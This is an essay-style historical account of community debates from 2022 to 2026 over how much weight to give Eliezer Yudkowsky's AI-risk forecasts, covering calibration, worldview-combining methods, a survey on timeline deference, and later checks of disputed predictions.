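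The debate with Hanson was harder to judge. The writer Gwern Branwen thought the previous decade had favoured Yudkowsky, because simple programs a few dozen lines long, given vastly more computing power, had replaced the many specialised systems Hanson expected. Garfinkel admitted that Hanson had praised Cyc, a project to build AI by hand-coding common knowledge, which now looked like a dead end. But he thought Hanson had been closer to the truth about the importance of data and computing power. Habryka had cited the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano as a critic of Hanson's predictions, but Christiano corrected him. Christiano had said that Hanson's forecasts of when advanced AI would arrive looked bad, but that the world looked more like Hanson's picture of gradual, widely spread progress. The result depends on which part of the debate one thinks mattered most, since the simplicity of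 the code supports Yudkowsky while its need for heavy computing supports Hanson.

Shah softened the criticism that Garfinkel had relied on for the fifth example. He said the 2016 talk could also have been a compressed version of a different argument. In that argument, people will build AI systems to achieve things, such systems will probably keep their goals separate from their beliefs about the world, and a capable system with bad goals would be dangerous. Shah found this more convincing, though not nearly as convincing as Yudkowsky seemed to.

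### Originality and calibration

The AI researcher Richard Ngo agreed that people were giving Yudkowsky's views too much weight, but he downvoted the post. He called Yudkowsky one of the few best thinkers in the world on a very difficult topic, and wrote that in a new field "a mixed track record is the price of entry". He argued that most people with cleaner records had avoided mistakes by making no large claims. Ngo thought deference was mainly useful for choosing which ideas to take seriously, since there are too many to examine them all. He therefore advised people to follow the general direction of Yudkowsky's views and correct for his overconfidence.

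Garfinkel replied that Ngo had shown Yudkowsky to be unusually innovative, but that this did not make his probabilities unusually reliable. In his view, the movement had already decided to take AI risk seriously and now needed to know whether the chance of everyone dying soon was 5% or 99%. He gave the example of someone who says in 2020 that there is a 50% chance of full-scale nuclear war within five years. After Russia invades Ukraine, other people raise their estimates, though not to anywhere near 50%. The forecaster was early and may have had a neglected insight, but that does not mean 50% was a reasonable estimate.

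Garfinkel still thought pioneers deserved some extra weight, other things being equal. But a pioneer may be attached to the theory, and may have been early only because they were too confident to wait for the evidence. Another commenter added that someone who tends to see doom in new technologies will spend more time looking for dangers, and so is more likely to find a real one that others have missed. If so, the fact that Yudkowsky spotted AI risk early is weak evidence that he lacks the bias Garfinkel suspected.

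Ngo's best evidence was that the movement had shifted strongly towards Yudkowsky's views over the previous decade. Gwern went further and credited Yudkowsky with creating the field whose members' views Garfinkel wanted to weigh against his. But if people shifted because they deferred to Yudkowsky, counting their agreement in his favour is the double counting that calebp had illustrated with Jemima and Mark. Some of the ideas were also not originally Yudkowsky's. One commenter quoted a December 1998 mailing-list exchange in which Yudkowsky suggested letting a superintelligent AI choose its own morality, and Bostrom told him that a machine could be highly intelligent without wanting to act morally.

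Ngo also objected to judging people by their public forecasts. Someone who states an independent impression will often sound more extreme than someone who reports an all-things-considered view. If readers reward the second person for sounding calibrated, they defer to people who are themselves deferring and undervalue people who contribute original ideas. This is a good reason to ask which kind of view a forecaster is reporting. The objection would excuse Yudkowsky's tone only if he privately gave more weight to other people's opinions than his public statements suggested.

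A forecaster can also be right but overconfident. Several commenters argued over Yudkowsky's certainty about the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible outcome of a measurement occurs. Christiano thought 99% was a defensible credence, but objected to Yudkowsky's comparison with the claim that the Earth goes round the Sun. Astronomers have observed the solar system directly, so that claim would hold even if physicists were deeply wrong about the laws of nature.

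### Shah and Ngo on whether the numbers matter

Ngo doubted that calibration had much effect on decisions. He wrote that even if Yudkowsky's credences were twice as high as they should be, this would rarely change whether to fund a project in a field as uncertain as AI safety. Another commenter disagreed because many important choices require weighing one grave danger against another. In nuclear policy, for example, there is an argument that each available strategy could lead to war.

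Shah thought Ngo was describing what a researcher needs. But a funder has to decide now whether to move nearly all biosecurity money into AI. Work to stop a pandemic from causing extinction matters only if AI does not kill everyone anyway, so if the chance of AI doom is *p*, the work has 1 − *p* times the value it would otherwise have.

| Chance of AI doom | Share of value left | Value divided by |
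|---|---|---|
| 99.99% | 0.01% | 10,000 |
| 95% | 5% | 20 |
| 50% | 50% | 2 |
| 5% | 95% | 1.05 |

Shah attributed the 99.99% to Yudkowsky, though he had heard it only second-hand, and put his own estimate below 50%, where the loss is less than a factor of two. Bensinger guessed that Yudkowsky's all-things-considered figure was less extreme. Another participant guessed about 95%, and thought the higher number was Yudkowsky's estimate "without miracles", assuming none of his claims was too pessimistic. Shah replied that even 95% left a large difference.

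Ngo answered with a calculation for another of Shah's examples, an organisation devoted to fixing Yudkowsky's health problems so that he could work more. Ngo assumed that its value depended mainly on whether a few claims behind Yudkowsky's research were true. Suppose Yudkowsky thinks this 90% likely and everyone else in the field thinks it 10% likely. A funder who gives Yudkowsky no special weight uses roughly 0.1. A funder who halves his 90% to correct for overconfidence, then gives the result 30% weight and the rest of the field's estimate 70%, gets 0.3 × 0.45 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.205. Deferring to Yudkowsky therefore only about doubles the organisation's estimated value.

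Shah called this "a crazy way to do cost-effectiveness analyses". By the same method, if one person were 70% sure that the advocates of deworming were right and another 50% sure, their estimates of its value could differ by a factor of only 1.4. Yet one charity can do many times more good than another. Ngo's calculation leaves out how much good the organisation would do if Yudkowsky were right, and Shah thought people disagreed about such questions by factors of thousands.

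The methods also treat confidence differently. The value of Ngo's project rises with the probability of Yudkowsky's view, so halving a credence in that view halves the project's value. Biosecurity work is worth more when the chance of escaping doom is higher. Halving a 99.99% credence in doom raises that chance from 0.01% to about 50%, which makes the work 5,000 times as valuable.

But Shah's factor of 10,000 applies only to someone who adopts Yudkowsky's figure outright. A funder might instead give it 30% of the weight and give the other 70% to people who put the chance of doom at 10%. She would then estimate a 63% chance that AI does not kill everyone, so biosecurity would lose a little over a third of its value, compared with a tenth if she ignored Yudkowsky. The difference is modest, as Ngo expected. Shah pointed out that Garfinkel was probably writing for people who gave a lot of weight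 to Yudkowsky's view as it stood, and for them the exact figure matters a great deal.

Ngo's stronger reply was that people should not take one number from a worldview and ignore the rest. He inferred that Yudkowsky also thought money could do very little to make AI safer. A funder who accepted both opinions would value biosecurity less, but would also expect less from moving the money to AI. Ngo proposed working out what each worldview recommends and then finding a compromise, an idea he soon developed into a general theory. Shah thought this was reasonable but said the weights would still matter, because cutting a worldview's share from 0.5 to 0.3 would redirect a fifth of the resources.

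### The reaction to "Death with Dignity"

Garfinkel thought the response to "Death with Dignity" showed how much people deferred to Yudkowsky. The post contained no substantial new arguments for doom, yet it alarmed many readers, and he could not imagine it having nearly as much effect if someone else had written it.

Bensinger replied that Yudkowsky had published hundreds of thousands of words on the difficulty of the problem in late 2021, so readers were not relying on his word alone. He added that most of the post was about how to think and behave in a desperate situation. Another commenter asked how many alarmed readers had finished those discussions, which were very long and had no summaries. The commenter also suggested that someone might read both sides' arguments and then rely on Yudkowsky's judgement of which were stronger.

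Others wondered whether Yudkowsky had simply persuaded people. In early June he had followed "Death with Dignity" with "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", which set out his arguments, and even old arguments would be new to some readers. One reader said he would probably have skipped "AGI Ruin" had a stranger written it, but had read it carefully because of Yudkowsky's record and writing ability. This reader was deferring about what to read, a kind of deference Ngo had recommended, and could still have rejected the conclusion. The size of the reaction shows that Yudkowsky's name brought his opinion a large audience. Finding out how many people adopted his probability on trust would have required asking them what they believed before and after, and why.

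Some commenters objected to discussing a person's credibility when people could answer his arguments instead. Garfinkel agreed that answering arguments was more useful overall, and said that Christiano's reply to "AGI Ruin", published the same day as Garfinkel's post, was the better thing to read. But he thought that someone with only ten hours to spend on the risks of nanotechnology might do best to spend most of that time finding out what different people believed and how far to trust each one. Bensinger also accepted discussion of track records, though he disliked how Garfinkel had done it. He thought Yudkowsky deserved a relatively large share of people's deference, but that people should defer much less overall.

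### Garfinkel's second thoughts

Garfinkel posted a long reassessment in the comments, accepting that he had not adequately supported his central thesis. He acknowledged obvious reasons to give Yudkowsky extra weight, since Yudkowsky had probably thought about AI risk for longer than anyone else and had developed many of the original arguments. Garfinkel believed that Yudkowsky's record of overconfidence at least cancelled out these reasons, but he had hardly tried to show it. He wrote that he should have either defended the claim properly or presented the post only as some evidence about Yudkowsky's reliability.

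He also regretted not explaining how he had chosen the examples. Some years earlier, he had read old papers and mailing lists to learn the history of the field, and came away thinking that a dramatic, confident belief about technology had guided Yudkowsky at each stage of his career. He chose the examples that came to mind first. When he realised he could not show they were representative, he labelled them cherry-picked instead of doing a full count. He would now add caveats to the example about coherence arguments, or drop it. He would also say more clearly that very high confidence in a fast takeoff had been unreasonable in the 2000s, whether or not one eventually happened.

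Garfinkel stood by his view that Yudkowsky's record suggested "a substantial bias toward dramatic and overconfident predictions". He also rejected the idea that Yudkowsky's influence was a reason to defer to him. Garfinkel thought Yudkowsky's judgement would deserve just as much trust if he had never published anything and a freak magnetic storm had put the same ideas into people's heads. One reader disagreed, arguing that Yudkowsky's decision to publish showed that he had recognised which ideas were important.

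Another reader challenged the phrase "at each stage of his career", since the two clearest failures both came at the very beginning. That objection seems right. The early failures are a reason to discount Yudkowsky's stated probabilities somewhat, particularly when he predicts that a technology will soon kill everyone, but they do not show that he deserves no more weight than any other experienced researcher. Ngo thought the post would have been more useful and less controversial if it had only said that people were overreacting to "Death with Dignity" and explained where Yudkowsky tended to be overconfident.

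## July 2022 to 2026: attempts to improve and measure deference

In *Making decisions using multiple worldviews* (13 July 2022), Ngo developed the idea he had put to Shah into a general method. A worldview, in his sense, is a set of opinions about the world, such as an ideology, a scientific theory or one person's outlook, that someone can work out without reference to other worldviews. He wrote for people who take several worldviews seriously but lack the time or knowledge to merge them. A funder who respects both Yudkowsky and Christiano is in this position.

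Such a funder would normally judge how accurate each person has been, average their credences, giving more weight to the more accurate people, and then decide what to do. Ngo called this the epistemic approach. He instead proposed what he called the policy approach, which is to work out what to do under each worldview first and then combine the answers.

### The college applicant

Ngo's main example is someone thinking of applying to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. On one worldview she will very likely get in but regret going, and on the other she has almost no chance of getting in but would be happy there. Ngo gives no figures, but suppose that on the first worldview her chance of admission is 0.9 and her chance of being glad she went, if admitted, is 0.1, and that these numbers are reversed on the second. Her chance of getting in and being glad is then 0.09 on either worldview.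 If she averages each number across the worldviews before multiplying, she gets 0.5 times 0.5, or 0.25, which is nearly three times as high. She may then spend months on an application that isn't worth making on either worldview.

The same mistake can make a good plan look worse than it is. A commenter on *Ingroup Deference*, a May 2023 post by the economist Philip Trammell, imagined a plan that you think has a 90% chance of earning $1,000, while experts think it has a 10% chance of earning $100. Averaging the chances and the payoffs separately gives a 50% chance of $550, for an expected value of $275. But the plan is worth $900 on your view and $10 on the experts', which average $455. The commenter concluded that people should very rarely base decisions on all-things-considered probabilities.

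Trammell replied that ordinary probability can already handle this. Suppose you see the corner of something buried that could be a treasure chest or a boulder. A chest would be easier to dig out, and only a chest is worth digging for. You multiply the chance that it is treasure by the chance of getting it out if it is, and then by what the treasure is worth. Trammell seems right. If the college applicant gives each worldview a 50% chance of being correct and works through each one separately, she gets the correct answer, 0.09. Both examples are good reasons to avoid averaging linked quantities one at a time, but not to give up all-things-considered credences.

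Ngo had expected this kind of reply. He thought most people did average one belief at a time, and he cited Garfinkel and Lewis as examples. He also doubted that people could average the final values, because worldviews often share no common unit. Multiplying all of one worldview's values by a thousand changes none of its recommendations but makes it dominate any average. This objection is stronger than the college example, though it matters less when the worldviews differ on facts but not on what is good.

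### Combining the advice

Ngo suggested imagining a parliament in which each worldview has votes in proportion to the weight you give it. Each worldview's delegate can use those votes on the decisions that matter most to that worldview and give way on the rest. When the decision is about money, each worldview can get a share of the budget. Half a budget usually does much more than half the good of the whole, because the best projects get funded first.

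He thought this also explained why people should listen to themselves more than Lewis recommended. Thousands of other people may be as trustworthy as you, so if you average everyone's credences, yours hardly count. But you usually understand your own worldview well enough to apply it to your circumstances, while you may have no idea what a stranger's implies for your career.

Ngo raised four objections to his own proposal and thought none of them was strong. One was that nobody had a formal procedure for finding a fair compromise, and that no compromise may exist if one worldview favors going left and another favors going right. He answered that real decisions usually offer more than two options. Another was that worldviews would have to understand each other well to bargain well, but the method is meant for cases where they don't. He replied that people find rough compromises intuitive even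 when the theory is complicated. He also wanted worldviews to have more influence over the people and situations they cared about most, but left the details as an open problem.

The remaining objection is directly relevant to Yudkowsky. If someone advises you on a dozen areas of life and you enter only one, you never find out how good the rest of the advice was, but you could have checked a dozen predictions. Ngo accepted that people would mostly have to judge worldviews by their predictions. He wanted them to treat predictions as a stand-in for the quality of advice, and so to care more about whether a prediction was novel and roughly right than about whether its probability was exact. In his exchange with Shah, he had pointed out that someone who gives nanotechnology a 50% chance of arriving within a decade will probably recommend working on it, as will someone who gives it 90%.

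Shah agreed that a good record of past advice would be better evidence than accurate beliefs, but he had no idea how to assess Yudkowsky's record sensibly. He also still thought the weights mattered. Ngo answered that doubling Yudkowsky's share from 10% to 20% would make little difference to funding for AI safety, because funders did not know how to use more money. Shah replied that it would affect where people went, since a movement that had been sending a tenth of its newcomers to train at MIRI would now send a fifth. The policy approach therefore doesn't avoid Garfinkel's question of how much weight Yudkowsky should get.

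One reader on LessWrong thought Ngo had given up too early on understanding the worldviews. Yudkowsky often makes no firm prediction about any one part of the problem, and claims only that the conditions for an easy solution cannot all hold at once. The reader wanted people to isolate that claim and ask where it applies. Ngo replied that other researchers deny the claim, so combining claims from both sides soon produces a contradiction, though the plans the two sides recommend may be compatible. He agreed that looking inside a worldview works better when people have time for it.

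### Whose timelines?

On 10 October, in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, Sam Clarke (2022) asked people to say where their opinions came from. AI timelines are forecasts of when AI will reach some level of ability, usually the ability to do most human work or transform the economy. Clarke suspected that few of the people who quoted timelines had worked them out for themselves, and that everything the community knew on the subject might come from about ten people. Listeners who treated each quoted date as independent would then count the same opinions more than once and become too confident. Cotton-Barratt's readers had discussed this double counting in May.

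He suggested some wording. One of his model speakers says she defers to Ajeya Cotra because Cotra seems to have thought about the question most. Cotra had written a long report that estimated when AI would arrive by comparing the computation needed to train it with various biological quantities. Another speaker spent half an hour putting his own numbers into Cotra's method and got a median of 2030, but doesn't know whether he accepts its assumptions. A third has no view and doesn't know whom to trust.

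A commenter recalled asking more than a dozen people in 2018 why they thought AI was about to reach a certain milestone. They said smart people they trusted had told them so. The commenter talked to a couple of those people, who had heard it from other smart people and from Demis Hassabis, the head of the AI company DeepMind. Hassabis turned out to be right about a year later, but almost nobody in the chain could or would explain the reasoning, so the listeners could not have told a good forecast from a bad one.

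Honest reporting is difficult because people do not always know they are deferring. Another commenter gave the example of hearing that AI is some number of years away for a list of technical reasons. The listener may think the reasons were persuasive when they really trusted the speaker and used the reasons as an excuse. The speaker may also have passed on only one side's arguments.

Clarke attached a survey to his request at the suggestion of Daniel Kokotajlo, who had complained under Savoie's post about how much people deferred on timelines. The survey asked respondents to name, in order, the three people or sources they deferred to most, and they could name themselves. Ninety-one users of the EA Forum and LessWrong replied.

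Clarke (2023), in *Deference on AI timelines*, reported that the two most common answers were the respondents' own independent impressions and Cotra, each at least twice as common as any other answer. Kokotajlo, Christiano, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky formed a middle group, each named roughly twice as often as anyone below them. Clarke and a colleague, McCaffary, also scored the answers by rank, with three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third. This changed the order slightly but not the groups.

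The survey counts against the idea that the community took its timelines mainly from Yudkowsky. It also supports part of Clarke's suspicion, because many of the most popular sources were not independent of each other. Clarke and McCaffary put Cotra, Karnofsky, Christiano and Cotra's report into one cluster because their views rested on similar assumptions or arguments. Clarke also suspected that some of the less popular sources deferred to the popular ones, which would mean there was more deference than the answers showed.

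The survey has several limitations. Anyone could answer, so the 91 respondents may differ from other Forum users, and even more from the people who make decisions about AI. It did not ask how much weight respondents gave to each source. Clarke had set no boundary between deference and an independent impression, so someone who spent an afternoon on Cotra's report might have called the result either one. He also thought that people with their own views might have been keener to respond, because it is "cool" to have them. A commenter added that some respondents might not admit, even to themselves, that they had no such view, and suggested framing the results as "Who do people claim to defer to?" Finally, the survey was about when advanced AI would arrive, whereas Garfinkel had worried about people borrowing Yudkowsky's probability of doom. A person could easily take a date from Cotra and a probability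 of doom from Yudkowsky.

Another commenter, Vasco Grilo, compared the answers with the weights that the research group Epoch had given to different forecasts. Epoch relied less on Cotra and more on the forecasting website Metaculus and a team of forecasters called Samotsvety.

A commenter on Clarke's original request had proposed a study that would measure how far people move when they learn someone else's view, which Clarke's survey could not do. Researchers would ask people for their probability of some claim, show them another person's probability, and then ask again. The commenter suggested comparing the new answers with the result of multiplying each person's original odds by the odds they were shown. Under this rule, someone who starts at 20% (odds of 1 to 4) and sees an expert's estimate of 60% (3 to 2) should move to 3 to 8, or about 27%. The rule works if the expert started from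 even odds and has separate evidence.

### What a borrowed opinion leaves out

Clarke worried mostly about confidence. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who had worked on AI risk since the mid-2010s, thought that deferring also damaged people's ability to use their beliefs. In *Dangers of deference*, dated 2 September 2022, he argued that people who adopt someone else's opinion don't get the detail that produced it, so they can't act on the opinion effectively or update it correctly. Suppose a student adopts Cotra's date of 2040, and then a company releases a surprisingly capable model. Cotra can check which of her assumptions the model affects, but the student knows only the date and has to wait for her to announce a new one.

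Benson-Tilsen thought that people who expect to defer also lose interest in new information, since it won't change what they do. He thought they often copy the wrong thing as well. They may guess a leader's beliefs from the leader's behaviour, or adopt a claim the leader made only to impress outsiders. He added, two months before FTX collapsed, that people who hand out money based on borrowed opinions leave room for hype and fraud.

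One reader called deference "obviously parasitic" and told people not to be afraid of being wrong. Benson-Tilsen disagreed because he thought the world was too complicated for anyone to manage without it. He still thought effective altruists in particular should defer less, but he wanted them to learn which kinds of deferring do the most harm and cut back on those. Another reader suggested that whether to defer should depend on the state of the field. If ten thousand experts are 95% sure of something, as with many medical claims, a layperson should normally go along with them, but if a hundred experts are about 60% sure, it makes more sense to look at the evidence. The reader thought many areas of AI safety were closer to the second case.

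Benson-Tilsen returned to the subject in November 2025 in *The problem of graceful deference*. He recalled that when people asked him in 2016 why he was working on decision theory, he would give an elaborate account of how it might help to control AI. He wished he had said that he was doing it mainly because Yudkowsky was, and because it seemed interesting and he knew mathematics. He considered Yudkowsky the best strategic thinker on the danger from AI, but thought the people around Yudkowsky had put too much into technical research and too little into persuading the world not to build dangerous AI. He blamed this on many people deferring at once. If they had said whom they were following, critics could have argued with Yudkowsky's position directly instead of facing what looked like a general consensus.

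Wei Dai, a longtime writer on decision theory and AI risk, doubted that Yudkowsky had earned this deference. He listed what he saw as Yudkowsky's strategic errors, including the belief that a small team could win a race to build safe AI, and said he had argued against them at the time. He suggested that Yudkowsky was good at explaining the background to the problem, and that people had wrongly trusted him to choose the overall approach too. This resembles Garfinkel's reply to Ngo that having original ideas does not make someone's probabilities reliable. Wei Dai also asked why people who meant to spend their careers on AI risk had not studied these questions for themselves. Benson-Tilsen answered that each question could take a whole career, and that he had told dozens of newcomers to stop trying so hard to defer.

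His follow-up, *Tools for deferring gracefully*, suggests that someone who can't defend a belief in a debate could name the person they got it from and invite the critic to argue with that person. They can also say what would make them stop trusting the source, such as a visible error in an important argument. A layperson can do this without being able to assess the subject. Benson-Tilsen advised people to treat those they defer to as stewards of their judgement, whom they can dismiss, and to keep a record of how well the stewards do. He left open how to choose a steward when you also have to rely on others to tell you who is reliable.

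### Trusting one's own community

Trammell had offered a partial answer to that question in *Ingroup Deference*. He had long thought that effective altruists should defer to each other no more than to anyone else, because otherwise they would end up in an echo chamber. But the movement seemed to have been ahead of most people on Covid and AI progress, and he wondered whether a better rule could explain why.

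His rule depends on how a community came to hold its unusual belief. If its members started with ordinary opinions and changed their minds after doing research, someone who watched this happen should move their own opinion towards the community's. If the members held the unusual opinion from the start, or joined because they held it, the observer should move back towards what everyone else thinks.

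He illustrated this with a population in which half the people initially give a claim a probability of 1/3 and the other half 1/2. Everyone knows that a woman has researched the claim. Her research had a 1 in 10 chance of justifying a rise of 1/6, a 1 in 10 chance of justifying an equal fall, and an 8 in 10 chance of showing nothing. She now puts the probability at 1/2. Either she started at 1/3 and found something, or she started at 1/2 and found nothing, which is eight times as likely. The chance that she found something is therefore 1 in 9, so a stranger should raise his probability by only a ninth of 1/6, or about two percentage points. A friend who knows that she started at 1/3 can infer that she found something and should go up by the full 1/6, while a friend who knows that she started at 1/2 should not move.

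Trammell admitted that applying this to AI takes judgement. He thought people who knew the movement well should give its members' estimates of AI risk only slightly more weight than other people's. Many members had been worried before anyone had done much research, and newcomers who found the worry crazy tended to leave. He gave much more weight to the movement's view that AI might cause explosive economic growth, because more of its members had started with typical expectations and changed them after study.

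Trammell also rejected the common argument that Yudkowsky deserves more trust than sceptics because the sceptics haven't engaged with the arguments. His example was Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta. Yudkowsky's decades of work are evidence for the danger, but Zuckerberg's doubt is evidence against it, because he knows that Yudkowsky is worried and is still unconvinced. Observers can discount that doubt if they have good reason to think Zuckerberg has misjudged where Yudkowsky's belief came from. The evidence about where it came from is mixed, because Yudkowsky feared extinction from nanotechnology before he feared it from AI.

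Newcomers were still struggling with the same choice in March 2026. In *why should i have opinions about ai timelines*, a LessWrong user described thinking that trying to improve on Cotra's and Kokotajlo's forecasts seemed pointless, because both were smarter, better informed and had spent thousands more hours on the question. The user had considered, half joking, rolling a die to choose a forecaster and planning a career around that person's forecast. The user rejected this partly because choosing whom to defer to already requires some opinion about AI. Choosing forecasters with good track records favours calibration, for example, while choosing the heads of AI companies favours inside information. The user decided to keep deferring but also to learn the arguments, since people need to understand why experts believe something to do useful work on it. Cotton-Barratt had given learners much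 the same advice in 2022.

A few people also publicly separated their own estimates from the ones they would give after deferring to others, as Clarke had asked. A commenter on the philosopher Toby Ord's March 2026 essay *broad timelines* gave a 25% chance that AI would fully automate AI research within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five. The commenter added that deferring to other experts would not lengthen these estimates by much.

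### The disputed predictions since 2022

Some of the forecasts that people argued over in 2022 can now be checked. Before the dispute, Christiano and Yudkowsky had each estimated the chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025. Christiano said about 8% and Yudkowsky at least 16%. In July 2025 systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems, which was enough for gold. Yudkowsky had given this result at least twice the probability Christiano had, so someone who had trusted them equally on such questions should now favour Yudkowsky by about two to one. This counts only slightly in his favour, because neither man had called the result likely, and a forecast about mathematics is little evidence about whether AI will kill everyone.

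The evidence on computing power has gone against Yudkowsky's 2008 picture of a basement project with very little hardware, which Garfinkel had already criticised. Companies now train the leading models on tens of thousands of specialised chips in purpose-built data centres. A later AI could still need far less, so the prediction has not strictly failed. But anyone who relied on Yudkowsky in 2008 would have expected the wrong kind of developer and too little hardware.

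The evidence on takeoff less clearly favors either side. By 2026 AI companies were using their own models to write much of their code and to help with their research, so AI had begun to speed up its own development, as Yudkowsky had long predicted. But this was happening inside large companies, over several years and with enormous amounts of hardware, which is closer to the gradual process Christiano described. The two disagreed most about what happens once AI can do the research without people, a point AI had not yet reached.
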